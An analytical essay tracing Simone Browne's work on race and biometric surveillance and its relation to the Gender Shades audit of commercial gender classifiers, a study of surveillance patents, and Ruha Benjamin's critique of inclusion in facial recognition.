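# Simone Browne's influence on critiques of facial recognition

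## What Browne argued about race and biometrics

Simone Browne is a scholar of Black studies at the University of Texas at Austin who writes about the surveillance of Black people. Her work entered debates about facial recognition, software that matches a face to a known identity, mainly through two publications. *Digital Epidermalization* (Browne, 2010), an article in *Critical Sociology*, examined identity documents and biometrics, the measurement of physical features such as faces, fingerprints and irises to identify people. Her book *Dark Matters: On the Surveillance of Blackness* (2015) placed the same technologies in a history that starts with the transatlantic slave trade. In the opening chapter, *Introduction, and Other Dark Matters*, Browne objects to treating surveillance as something that began with new technologies. Her two examples of such technologies are automated facial recognition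 and drones.

### Four kinds of face analysis

Critics of these systems often conflate four operations. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face, and where. Facial classification assigns the face to a category, such as "male" or "female", without identifying the person. Verification compares a face with a single stored record, as when a passport gate checks a traveler against their passport photograph. Identification searches for a face in a database, as when police compare a still from a security camera with a collection of mugshots. Only verification and identification are facial recognition. In *Auto Essentialism*, Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021) similarly distinguish identifying individuals from identifying aspects of them, such as emotion, race or gender.

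Facial recognition begins with enrollment, in which the software converts a face into a template, in effect a list of numbers, and stores it. Later it converts a new image the same way, scores how similar the two templates are, and declares a match if the score passes a set threshold. Errors at each step have different consequences. If detection fails, a gate stays closed; if enrollment fails, the person never gets into the system; and a false match in a police search can make the wrong person a suspect. The error rate of a gender classifier is therefore not the error rate of a police search. Browne's own evidence about race comes mostly from enrollment and classification.

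### Lanterns, brands and runaway notices

In April 1712 enslaved people in New York rose against their owners. Governor Robert Hunter reported to London that the rebels had killed nine people, that a court had condemned 27 of them, and that the colony had executed 21. *Letters of 1712 Slave Revolt* (2021) reproduces Hunter's dispatch and the ordinance that followed. On March 14, 1713, the city's Common Council forbade any "Negro or Indian slave" over fourteen to be in the streets south of the Fresh Water, a pond on the town's northern edge, more than an hour after sunset without a lantern and a lighted candle. Anyone convicted faced 39 lashes at the public whipping post if their owner wished it.

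The 1731 version, *A Law for Regulating Negroes and Slaves in the Night Time*, added "Mulatto" slaves and spelled out the exceptions. Enslaved people needed no lantern when they were with their owner or a white member of the household, and up to three of them on their owner's business could share one. Any of "his Majesty's Subjects" in the city could seize a slave walking without a required lantern and take them to a magistrate, or to the watch-house if it was late. The slave then stayed in jail until the owner paid the captor four shillings and covered the costs of prosecution. *Gradual Emancipation*, from the Northeast Slavery Records Index, recounts that the rule continued after British government ended, and that in March 1784 the council set a penalty of fifteen lashes for going without a candle.

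Retellings tend to be imprecise about who was bound by these laws and who enforced them. Greene's *Digital Dark Matters*, a long and mostly admiring review of the book, describes them as covering all Black and Indigenous people, when they covered only those who were enslaved. In *The Surveillance of Blackness*, an interview with Garcia-Rojas for the news site Truthout, Browne herself said that the law deputized any white person, which is narrower than the 1731 wording. In practice the difference may have been small. A passer-by in the dark had little besides skin color to tell a slave from a free person, so free Black New Yorkers presumably risked being stopped by strangers too.

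Browne calls the lantern a "supervisory device" because its legal purpose was to let other people see the person who carried it. Jezebel's *New York City has been shining surveillance lights on its black population* quotes Browne describing it as a prosthesis that left the Black body "knowable, locatable, and contained within the city." She calls this enforced visibility "black luminosity." The slave supplied the light, and any bystander could do the watching. Browne finds in this arrangement the legal framework of stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. Both give someone authority to stop a person on sight, but that similarity doesn't show that modern stop powers grew out of the ordinances. Showing that would take a legal history of the centuries in between.

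Slave traders and owners burned marks into skin so that others could read a body as property, and Browne counts this branding as a biometric technology. Runaway notices circulated descriptions of fugitives' bodies to strangers who might catch them. Browne also discusses the *Book of Negroes*, a ledger of three thousand formerly enslaved people who left New York in 1783, mainly on British ships, with entries such as "3 scars in her face." She argues that it was the first government document for migration between the United States and Canada to tie bodily markers explicitly to the right to travel. A way of dividing people into groups and keeping the result on file carries over from these practices to facial recognition, though, as Greene points out, they do not amount to a direct line of technical development.

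Browne calls such practices racializing surveillance, meaning surveillance that serves to "reify boundaries along racial lines, thereby reifying race," often with discriminatory and violent results. To reify race is to treat something people have made as a fact of nature, so on this definition surveillance helps to produce the racial groups being watched. Browne borrows an example from the media scholar John Fiske, in which Black men are disciplined for standing and talking on a street, or for passing one another an unseen object, while white men who do the same go unnoticed. In the reference article *Racializing Surveillance*, Crichlow credits Browne with developing the framework, which scholars now apply to borders, policing, military operations and finance.

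Browne also describes how people resisted surveillance. The inventor Steve Mann coined "sousveillance" for watching from below, as when a bystander films the police. Browne extends the idea with "dark sousveillance," which covers the tactics people used to escape slavery and the close knowledge of surveillance those tactics required. Enslaved people forged passes, sang songs that warned of patrols, and tied ropes across bridges to trip the patrollers' horses. Ellen Craft escaped in 1848 by posing as a white man who owned her husband. Most of Browne's examples are of Black people, though she includes an 1851 handbill in which the white abolitionist Theodore Parker warned Black Bostonians about slave catchers.

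### From epidermalization to digital epidermalization

Browne's technical argument starts from a scene in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952) by Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique. Someone cries "Look, a Negro!" and Fanon finds that white onlookers have already decided what he is. Browne defines this experience, epidermalization, as "the imposition of race on the body." The onlookers give his skin its meaning, drawing on what Fanon called "a thousand details, anecdotes, stories." Browne takes the related phrase "epidermal thinking," for seeing racial meaning in bodies, from the theorist Paul Gilroy. Gilroy traced this way of seeing to a particular historical system, which implies that people could stop seeing this way.

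In digital epidermalization, a machine takes over part of the onlooker's role. A scanner captures part of the body, an algorithm codes it as a template, a computer compares the template with a database, and an official acts on the result. In passages from the book that Lentin quotes in *Black sousveillance against 'prototypical whiteness'*, Browne describes a "disembodied gaze" that produces "a truth about the racial body" regardless of what the person being scanned may claim. The result looks objective because no one at the gate seems to have decided it. Browne responds that people design and operate these machines, so human judgment enters the process well before the traveler arrives.

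The main case in Browne's 2010 article involved a paper passport. In 2003 the US immigration service put a Canadian citizen on a flight to India under an expedited removal order. Some details come only from Knowt's *AMCULT Reading*, a student's notes on the article and therefore a weak source. According to the notes, officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport thought the woman, Berna Cruz, had a forged passport and asked why her name was not Singh. Canadian officials later confirmed that the passport was genuine. The case supports Browne's claim that an official's reading of a body can override a valid document. It is poor evidence that biometrics make matters worse, since a fingerprint match might have cleared Cruz. According to the same notes, Browne leaves open whether a biometric passport would restrain a border guard's discretion or entrench it.

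### What the biometric papers reported

Browne used the industry's own published research as evidence that race affects how biometric technology works. According to Knowt's summary, Nanavati, Thieme and Nanavati (2002) reported that fingerprint systems more often failed to enroll older people, manual workers with worn fingertips, and people of Asian or Pacific Rim descent, especially women. Face systems more often failed to enroll very dark-skinned users because the lighting and cameras suited lighter skin. Iris scanners recorded the eye in 256 shades of gray, and dark irises clustered at one end of the scale, which presumably gave the software less contrast. Lao and Kawade (2004) described searching for faces by measurements of a feature, such as the thickness of the mouth. Li, Zhou and Geng (2004) used racial differences to tailor their model. Browne also discussed a report that used pictures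 of the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise as the prototypical Black man and white man, respectively.

Browne's use of a paper by Gao and Ai shows how she gets from findings like these to a thesis. Gao and Ai studied software that labels a photographed face "male" or "female," and reported that the classifier "is inclined to classify Africans as males and Mongoloids as females." This bias makes the software more likely to label Black men and Asian women correctly, but also more likely to mislabel Black women as male and Asian men as female. Its overall accuracy could look respectable even if most of the errors fell on Black women and Asian men.

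Browne compares such research to older pseudo-scientific writing on race and sex. Gao and Ai treated "Mongoloid," a term from an abandoned scheme of racial types, as a usable technical label. The errors also matched a long-standing claim by racist writers, noted by Lentin, that Black women were masculine and Asian men feminine.

Browne infers prototypical whiteness from the enrollment failures and the classifier, meaning that developers build biometric systems around white or light-skinned bodies as the standard. In the book, Browne writes that whiteness is "privileged in enrollment, measurement, and recognition processes." Browne draws on the film scholar Richard Dyer, who argued that white people have come to seem to have a special relationship to light. *Biometrics, infrastructural whiteness, and the racialized zero degree of nonrepresentation* (2007) had already associated biometrics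 with a white default three years before Browne's article appeared.

The enrollment findings support Browne's inference that whiteness is the norm fairly directly, at least for face systems, because the cameras and lighting did suit lighter skin. The fingerprint findings support it less well, because age and manual labor wear down fingertips of every color. The sentence from Gao and Ai gives the direction of the errors but no rate, and an unbalanced set of training photographs could produce the same pattern without anyone choosing whiteness as the norm. That possibility does little to weaken Browne's argument, because a default can exist without anyone intending it. Testing the argument still required counting errors by group, as Joy Buolamwini later did for commercial gender classifiers. MIT Media Lab's *Even when spotting gender, current face recognition tech works better for white dudes*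 reports that the classifiers misgendered 35 percent of dark-skinned women and under 1 percent of light-skinned men.

Reviewers noticed the same preference for theory and archive over sustained measurement. Greene praised the book above all as a reflection on method, and singled out the chapter on lantern laws and the *Book of Negroes* for its careful empirical work. Greene thought the airport chapter was the weakest because Browne stops doing historical research there and stays in the present. Greene also wanted a longer study of a single practice, such as enforcement of the Fugitive Slave Act. On its page for *Dark Matters*, Browne's publisher quotes Megan Wood, who called the book a "theoretical tour de force" in *Surveillance & Society*, and another reviewer who found it "at times analytically digressive."

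### Failure on dark skin, and surveillance that works

Browne's material supports two separate claims, and better cameras, better lighting and more varied training photographs could address only the first. That claim is that biometric systems fail on dark skin, and the evidence for it comes from the enrollment studies and the classifiers. She also uses the lantern laws and the branding of enslaved people to show that surveillance singles out Black people even when it works. Improving the technology would not have solved this problem, since a brighter candle would have made the law of 1713 more effective and a clearer brand served the slave owner better.

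The claims can conflict. Going unrecognized is a problem for a traveler at a passport gate, but a demonstrator filmed by a police camera may welcome it. In *Dark Matters*, an interview with Canadian Art, Browne observed that many facial recognition technologies are ill-equipped to recognize darker skin, and then found something liberating in going unseen. Reading her remark only as a complaint about accuracy would miss this second point.

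Later critics often take up only one of these claims. A writer in Inquest, discussing a lawsuit against the facial recognition company Clearview AI, drew on Browne for the history of branding, a use that doesn't depend on error rates. In 2010, Browne proposed a "critical biometric consciousness" that would make room for people to refuse epidermal thinking. According to Knowt's summary, it consists of informed public debate, accountability for governments and companies, and recognition of rights over one's own body data as human rights. These demands apply equally to accurate and faulty systems, though a government could meet all of them and still use biometrics.

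## The "Gender Shades" audit and the research that followed

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured the error rates of three commercial products for different groups. Browne's evidence for a white default in biometrics had not included such rates. Joy Buolamwini was a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. They conducted an algorithmic audit, a test of a system's outputs, by giving the software photographs of people whose gender they had already recorded and comparing how often it got gender wrong in each group.

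### A benchmark of parliamentarians

Developers usually test face software on a standard set of photographs, called a benchmark. If a benchmark includes few people from a particular group, a high overall score can hide the software's errors on that group. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of IJB-A, which the US government had released, and 86.2 percent of Adience, a benchmark for gender classification. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of IJB-A, or about 22 people out of 500. A classifier could have misgendered all of them and still scored above 95 percent accuracy.

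Their replacement, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Women held a large share of the seats in these parliaments, and the populations of the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the range of human skin color. Because the parliamentarians had posed for the camera in steady light, Buolamwini and Gebru expected the software to make more errors on everyday photographs.

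Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and people within one category vary widely in color. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify skin from Type I, the lightest, to Type VI, the darkest. After a dermatologist assigned the final labels, they counted Types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The scale is coarse at the dark end, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white. Sorting by skin type also makes their question different from Browne's. She wrote about race as something onlookers and machines impose on a body, whereas the audit would count a light-skinned Black American as lighter.

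The gender labels came from names, titles and appearance. Buolamwini and Gebru used only "male" and "female" because the products did, and they called this view of gender reductionist.

### What the classifiers got wrong

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a company based in China. The table gives the error rates from their paper, in percent.

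| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

"Gender Shades" defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make it the share of "female" or "male" labels that were wrong. The published numbers look more like the share of each group that the software misgendered. For example, the average of IBM's rates for darker women and darker men, weighted by the number of people in each group, matches the 22.4 percent reported for all darker faces.

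A buyer who saw only the last column would have thought all three products were right about nine times in ten. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the benchmark but at least 61 percent of the errors. Testing by gender alone or by skin type alone would have shown a gap, but not how concentrated the errors were among darker-skinned women.

Many of the African portraits had lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which could have explained the difference in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had good portraits and members of many skin types. Microsoft's classifier misgendered 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Face++ misgendered 36.0 percent of those women, and IBM 33.1 percent. These results largely rule out photo quality as the explanation, although the subset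 contained only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to estimate their error rate precisely.

The cause is less certain. None of the companies said what photographs it had trained its software on. Buolamwini and Gebru thought skin color might not be the only cause, because darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data.

The audit tested facial classification, not facial recognition, and Buolamwini and Gebru left verification and identification to future work. They did cite a 2012 study of recognition by Klare and colleagues, which reported that systems used by US law enforcement were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. That finding bears more directly on a police search than the audit's famous 34.7 percent error rate.

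### Where the audit's ideas came from

Browne does not appear in the audit's reference list. Buolamwini and Gebru cite Lorna Roth's 2009 article on "Shirley cards" for the point that default camera settings favor light skin. Photo laboratories used these reference pictures to calibrate color film, and Kodak's showed white women until the 1990s, according to *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (Leslie, 2020).

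Gao and Ai, whose classifier had tended to label African faces as male, are also missing from the list. Face++'s results closely fit the same pattern, so its low error rate for darker men is probably a side effect of that bias and poor evidence that it handled dark skin well.

Buolamwini and Gebru did not start from Browne's work, but their result supports her claim about biometric failure. Their independence makes the audit better evidence for the claim than a study designed to illustrate it, but it also means that the audit cannot count as an example of her influence.

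Browne's other claim, that surveillance singles out Black people even when it works, appears in the audit only as background. Buolamwini and Gebru note that police can still frequently target a group that has few faces in the benchmarks. They cite a 2016 report by Clare Garvie and colleagues at Georgetown Law, which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to face recognition searches. The audit measured only the systems' errors. Buolamwini and Gebru also said that accountability should include consent and redress, which come close to Browne's demand for rights over one's own body data, but they did not pursue either.

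In *Race and Gender*, a later overview of bias in AI, Gebru goes further. She argues that a gender classifier can reinforce stereotypes however accurate it is, and complains that few researchers ask whether some technologies should exist at all. This resembles Browne's position, but neither the footnotes nor the bibliography mentions her. The bibliography lists Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*, so some of Browne's ideas may have reached Gebru indirectly. Gebru credits the idea of testing gender and skin type together to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined "intersectionality" for the way forms of discrimination combine. Crenshaw's standard example is a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired women and Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black people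 were men in its factories. An average error rate can similarly hide a high error rate for one group.

In the abstract of her doctoral dissertation, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits*, Buolamwini (2022) credits Black feminist epistemology, intersectionality and the "outsider within" standpoint, but does not name Browne. This is weak evidence against Browne's influence, since an abstract has little room for names. Buolamwini's phrase for discrimination embedded in algorithmic systems, "the coded gaze," recalls the "disembodied gaze" that Browne found in biometrics. But "gaze" had long been a common term in film and feminist theory, and the two scholars could easily have adopted it separately.

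Browne and Buolamwini are directly connected through the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which Buolamwini founded. The AJL lists Browne as a guest speaker at a summit on resisting face scans in airports, the setting of a chapter in *Dark Matters*. The event shows that the two women share a cause, but it isn't evidence about the origins of the 2018 audit.

### How papers that cite both use Browne

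Later writers brought the two bodies of work together. The easiest way to judge what they took from Browne is to ask what would be left of each paper without her work. The three examples below illustrate a passing citation, a borrowed concept and a borrowed argument, but they are too few to show how common each use is in computing research.

*Facing Identity* (Santo, 2024), a literature review written at the University of Michigan, cites Browne in part of one sentence. Santo credits her with showing that Blackness was central to surveillance before facial recognition existed, with roots in the tracking and policing of Black people under slavery. Santo then turns to Buolamwini and Gebru, and wrongly describes their work as a test of face detection. The review uses Browne as historical background, and its own question, how people form and perform identity through digital faces, doesn't depend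 on her work.

Leslie draws on Browne in a guide published by the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. One of the guide's cases is a Hewlett-Packard webcam that in 2009 followed a lighter-skinned shop worker's face but stopped moving when a darker-skinned colleague took his place. Hewlett-Packard said its software looked for contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and might struggle in poor light. Leslie traces the failure to what Browne calls the logic of prototypical whiteness. In Leslie's account, the designers chose a method that suited pale faces under normal lighting and then apparently did not test it thoroughly on anyone else.

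Leslie also uses "digital epidermalization" for the racial categories that people impose when they label training photographs. The example is UTKFace, a set of 20,000 images in which everyone is labeled White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others." By contrast, Leslie approves of how carefully Buolamwini and Gebru justified using skin type. Leslie uses Browne's terms to connect a badly chosen algorithm with a badly labeled dataset. The explanation of the webcam would hold without them, though, because Leslie also draws on Roth and Richard Dyer for the history of photography's bias toward light skin.

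*AI and Blackness* (Dancy and Saucier, 2021) draws its reasoning from Browne. It begins with the *Book of Negroes* and the New York lantern laws as examples of officials and strangers looking closely at Black people without treating them as fully human. Browne calls this "boundary maintenance," and Dancy and Saucier conclude from it that being seen differs from being recognized as a person. They apply this distinction to the audit. If software learns to classify Black faces correctly, Black people may become easier to watch, and a fairer system may "exacerbate" the surveillance they already live under.

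This argument relies mainly on Browne's history, and it has two weaknesses. Dancy and Saucier say that Buolamwini and Gebru studied facial recognition systems, but those systems classified gender, and a better gender classifier does not by itself help the police find anyone. Dancy and Saucier also offer no evidence that improved accuracy has led to more surveillance. They measured bias in ConceptNet, a database of word associations. Even after its makers had tried to remove bias, it scored "black man" at 0.324 for relatedness to "beast" and "white man" at 0.031. That is a striking result about language, but it can't show how more accurate facial analysis affects surveillance.

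Some papers fall between these uses. In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, da Hora (2026) cites the audit for differences in error rates and cites Browne several times for the idea that surveillance turns Blackness into an object of capture. Browne's work helps place the paper's argument in a tradition, but da Hora's central concept, "epistemicide," comes from the Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro, who used it for the denial of Black people's authority as knowers. Da Hora extends the term to software that replaces a face with a string of numbers and then treats the numbers as the person's identity.

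### Browne in a study of surveillance patents

Browne's work has also reached computer vision research, the study of software that interprets images, independently of the audit. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) cites *Dark Matters* repeatedly but does not cite *Gender Shades*. *Nature* published a later version in 2025, and a bilingual press release from Nature Asia, *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), summarizes its design and main results. The researchers collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference, covering 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample that the researchers read closely, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents involved extracting data about people.

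Trinity College Dublin, where the study's coauthor Abeba Birhane works, reported that Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT were the top institutions whose research contributed to such patents. The United States ranked first among countries, followed by China and Britain. The study also found that authors often wrote about detecting "objects" when they meant people, which makes the research sound less like surveillance than it is.

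The significance of the fivefold rise depends on what counts as a surveillance patent. In the 2023 version, Kalluri and colleagues counted any patent containing at least one word from a list indicating bodies, body parts, places where people live or other personal data. They tested each word by reading ten patents that used it, and dropped the unreliable ones from the list. By this measure, half of the papers cited in patents during the 1990s were cited in surveillance patents, compared with 79 percent in the 2010s. Much of the fivefold rise therefore came from growth in patenting overall, since the number of papers cited in any patent had tripled. The definition is also broad enough that a patent for helping a car avoid pedestrians could qualify, and some patented inventions may never have been used.

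In their 2023 paper, Kalluri and colleagues cite Browne mostly to help define surveillance. They cite her on the hiding of cameras in everyday objects, the collection and sharing of data without consent, and the idea that surveillance makes visible what people could previously keep unseen. They say very little about Blackness, the subject of the book they cite. Their evidence is still relevant to her argument because it concerns what the technology is for, regardless of its error rates.

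### Is the default white, or local?

Browne's idea of prototypical whiteness holds that developers build biometrics around white or light-skinned bodies, so their products should work best on those bodies. Microsoft's and IBM's error rates for lighter-skinned men, 0.0 and 0.3 percent, fit this well. So does the mix of people in the photographs that developers used. Labeled Faces in the Wild, for years a standard test for recognition software, was 83.5 percent white and 77.5 percent male, according to an estimate that Buolamwini and Gebru cite.

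A rival explanation is that developers build for whoever is in the majority around them. Phillips and colleagues reported in 2011 that recognition algorithms from Western countries tended to do better on Western faces, and those from Asian countries on Asian faces. Gebru similarly describes the dominant group as white people in the United States and Han people in China. On this view, American and European companies produce a white default, and a company elsewhere would produce a different one.

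Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ to see whether the pattern held for gender classification. But their benchmark drew on three African and three Nordic parliaments, so it could not show how well a Chinese company's product did on Chinese faces. Face++ misclassified 4.7 percent of lighter-skinned faces, compared with 0.7 percent for Microsoft and 3.2 percent for IBM. We would expect this higher error rate if there were a local default, but a single Chinese product is weak evidence for one.

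Neither explanation covers everything. In 2009 an Asian American blogger complained that a Nikon camera kept warning that her relatives had blinked when their eyes were open. Leslie suggests that the software could not tell narrower eyes from closed ones. Nikon is a Japanese company, so a simple theory of local majorities would not have predicted this. Browne's wording is also consistent with some of the Asian results, because many East Asian people are light-skinned. A default that suits Han faces is evidence against whiteness as the universal standard, but it can still leave dark-skinned people worst served everywhere. Software from countries with Black majorities would be a much better test, and the local explanation would be considerably stronger if that software worked best on dark skin.

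The evidence favors a narrower version of Browne's claim, in which whiteness was the default in much Western face software and in the datasets behind it. It does not show that every developer started with that default, or that the 2017 gaps have stayed the same size. According to Gebru, Microsoft and IBM both released new versions within six months of the audit's publication. The rates in the table therefore describe older products and are probably out of date for at least those two companies.

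The main public tests of facial recognition itself come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Leslie notes that NIST's studies from 2002 to 2019 found significant racial and gender bias in widely used algorithms. da Hora cites NIST results in which database searches produced more false positives for women of African descent than for Eastern European men. Because these groups differ in both sex and ancestry, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to each.

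A false positive also differs from the enrollment problems Browne collected. Better lighting might have fixed some of those problems, but even a clear photograph can produce a false match.

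## Ruha Benjamin's "Race After Technology" and the case against inclusion

Better training photographs may stop facial recognition software from failing on dark skin, but they don't prevent surveillance that works as intended from singling out Black people. Ruha Benjamin, who studies race and technology at Princeton University, addresses this kind of surveillance in her book *Race After Technology* (2019). She asks why Black people should want to be easier to identify when police are among those identifying them.

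### The New Jim Code

Benjamin sets out her main concept, the "New Jim Code," in the book's introduction. The term refers to the use of new technologies that "reflect and reproduce existing inequities" but are promoted and seen as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of an earlier era. She adapted the name from Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow*. "Jim Crow," originally a character in an 1832 minstrel show, became shorthand for legal segregation in the American South. Alexander argued that mass imprisonment had created a new racial caste system, in which the label "criminal" permits discrimination without mentioning race.

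Some of the designs Benjamin describes openly strengthen racial hierarchies. Many more ignore social divisions and so reproduce them, and some are meant to remove bias but add to it. One of her examples is California's gang database. An audit found that 87 percent of the people listed were Black or Latino, and that the database included babies under the age of one, some of them recorded as self-described gang members.

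Technology can cause racial harm without anyone intending it. In *Engineered Inequity*, the book's first chapter, Benjamin (2019) discusses an automatic soap dispenser that worked for a white hand but not a Black one. The sensor needs infrared light to bounce back from the hand, and darker skin absorbs more of it. This explains the failure, but not why the manufacturer chose that sensor or how it missed the problem in testing.

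Browne had made a similar point about biometrics, whose results look objective because the human judgments behind them are hidden. Benjamin's concept covers much more, including hiring, welfare and credit scores. Its name comes from Alexander.

### A webcam and a passbook camera

The third chapter, *Coded Exposure*, begins by contrasting technologies that fail to detect Black people with others that expose them to heavy surveillance. Its example of the first is the Hewlett-Packard webcam that failed to follow a Black user's face, a failure Leslie had attributed to prototypical whiteness. Mukherjee (2016), in *To See and Not to See*, describes the YouTube video that made the failure famous. More than three million people watched the user, who went by Black Desi, try out the camera with a white colleague. He joked that his Blackness was interfering with the computer's ability to follow him.

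Browne had already discussed this video in *Dark Matters*. Lingel (2016) writes in *Review of Dark Matters* that it comes at the end of the book, where it completes a history of people in power alternately demanding and refusing to see Black people. The title of Browne's epilogue, "When Blackness Enters the Frame," fits the video. Benjamin pairs invisibility with exposure in much the same way, but cites a 2016 source by Bowles for the webcam. The shared example is weak evidence that Benjamin borrowed it from Browne, because by 2016 Lingel had already come across the video in several papers and talks.

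The webcam was designed to detect faces, not to identify people. Benjamin nevertheless moves from it to police suspects, whom she describes as "seen too much via surveillance practices and not enough via software." The phrase "not enough via software" conflates two errors, failing to detect a face and matching it to the wrong person, and the webcam illustrates only the first.

Benjamin's Polaroid example supports her argument better because the technology worked. South African officials used the company's ID-2 camera, which had a button to boost the flash, to photograph Black people for the passbooks that restricted their movements under apartheid. Black employees in the United States, led by the photographer Ken Williams and the chemist Caroline Hunter, organized a protest, and after seven years of pressure Polaroid left South Africa. The lantern laws Browne describes also used light to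 make Black people visible to the authorities, though Benjamin doesn't make the comparison.

She is much kinder to Tecno Mobile, a Chinese company that advertised a phone in sub-Saharan Africa as good at photographing dark-skinned people in low light. Tecno and Polaroid were solving nearly the same technical problem, but phone owners choose when to take a picture and what to do with it, a choice passbook holders didn't have.

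### What Benjamin takes from Browne

Benjamin names Browne once in the body of "Coded Exposure," while discussing software that predicts a suspect's appearance from DNA. Benjamin points out that police acted on predicted guilt long before they had such software. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), for example, the Supreme Court allowed officers to stop and frisk people on reasonable suspicion. Some critics consider pre-emptive policing incompatible with the presumption of innocence. Benjamin adds that, as Browne has shown, such policing is consistent with the long history of racial surveillance that Black people have endured.

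The endnote to that sentence cites the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a group that monitors the Los Angeles police. None of the chapter's notes clearly cites a work by Browne. One note reads "Brown 2017," but Browne's article and book date from 2010 and 2015, so it may well refer to someone else.

Benjamin (2016) had used Browne's work much more fully three years earlier, in *Catching Our Breath*. She quoted *Dark Matters* on treating surveillance as ongoing rather than as something that new technologies started. She also explained digital epidermalization, whose techniques include facial recognition, and concluded that these techniques treat the body as evidence that overrides people's own accounts of who they are and where they belong. Benjamin then extended the idea to DNA tests of tribal membership, which had led some Native American tribes to remove people with long-standing ties to them.

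The same article presents Browne's "critical biometric consciousness," which includes the right to one's own body data. Benjamin then proposes an "abolitionist consciousness," a way of thinking about how people exercise freedom both with and against science and technology. She does not say that her idea came from Browne's.

Browne's influence on the 2019 chapter is therefore probably greater than its one mention of her suggests, though it is hard to trace. Benjamin writes that a suspect's "own body is called upon to testify against itself," which is close to her own earlier reading of Browne. But in the nearest endnote, Benjamin thanks the legal scholar Patricia Williams, either for that idea or for the one next to it.

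Most of the chapter's material on visibility comes from writers other than Browne. Benjamin draws directly on Fanon for the experience of being looked at without being truly seen, so her use of the "Look, a Negro!" scene need not come from Browne. She takes the phrase "visibility is a trap" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, but objects that the danger is far from equal for everyone. Roth is her source for the history of color film, including the complaints from chocolate and furniture makers that finally got the industry's attention. She cites Buolamwini for the contrast between technologies that miss Black people and those that expose them.

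Benjamin quotes Britt Rusert, a historian of early African American science, who describes people "trapped between regimes of invisibility and spectacular hypervisibility." Through Rusert, Benjamin also quotes Jasmine Nichole Cobb, who argued that invisibility has been both a condition imposed on Black people and a tactic they could use. Cobb's point is the closest of these to Browne's concept of dark sousveillance, and a reader who knew only Browne's work could easily credit it to Browne.

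### Benjamin's question and Buolamwini's objection

In an interview for PRINT's *Design Matters*, Buolamwini recalled testing face-tracking software for an art project at MIT. It failed to detect her face but detected one she had drawn on her hand, and then a white mask. The experience led to the AJL and to her call for "full spectrum inclusion." Benjamin agrees that inclusion and accuracy are worthy goals in the abstract, but asks what it means to be "more accurately identifiable, in an unjust set of social relations."

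Benjamin points out that better software makes Black people easier to identify. Police are major users of facial recognition, and they compare faces with watch lists on which Black people are overrepresented. She also denies that innocence and criminality are objective states an algorithm could detect, because institutions with a racist history help decide who counts as a criminal. An accurate match may therefore just deliver someone more efficiently to an unjust institution. She concludes that this kind of inclusion is "more akin to possession."

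Just before making her own case, Benjamin quotes Buolamwini raising the obvious objection, which is that innocent people may be identified as suspects if these systems stay in use and nobody improves them. Benjamin's answer to this objection is the least convincing part of her argument. Institutions influence which acts count as crimes and whom the police pursue, but whether a particular man robbed a particular shop is a matter of fact. If a false match sends police after someone else, a more accurate system might have spared that person.

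Greater accuracy could still lead to more false matches if it encouraged police to run more searches. If a new system halved the rate of false matches and police responded by searching three times as often, the number of false matches would rise by half. Benjamin gives no evidence on whether police behave this way, though the answer matters a great deal to her argument.

Benjamin has a stronger case against including people's faces in training data without their consent. Zimbabwe's government contracted with a Chinese company for a facial recognition program covering millions of citizens, whose faces would help the company's database distinguish between ethnic groups. Benjamin says those citizens have no rights over the data or the systems built with it, which would be objectionable even if the software never made a mistake. Her claim that Zimbabwe is helping Chinese officials criminalize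 Black people is weaker because she gives no example of this.

Buolamwini's public position has moved toward Benjamin's. In testimony to Congress, Buolamwini (2019) described the AJL's purpose as creating "a world with more ethical and inclusive technology." In a 2025 interview with PRINT, she said that "accurate systems can be abused" and warned that perfect identification combined with cameras everywhere would provide the infrastructure to track where people worship and protest. She said she had recognized this while doing the audit research, so her account doesn't show that Browne or Benjamin persuaded her.

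### Two arguments for staying unrecognized

The software developer Nabil Hassein made much the same case two years before Benjamin's book. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, Hassein (2017) responds to Buolamwini and shares the AJL's goals "abstractly," but as an opponent of police and prisons, he doubts that reliable identification would serve Black people's interests. He notes that law enforcement databases already covered half of American adults, and that Baltimore police had used facial recognition to identify participants in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Correct matches endangered those participants, so greater accuracy would have made their situation worse.

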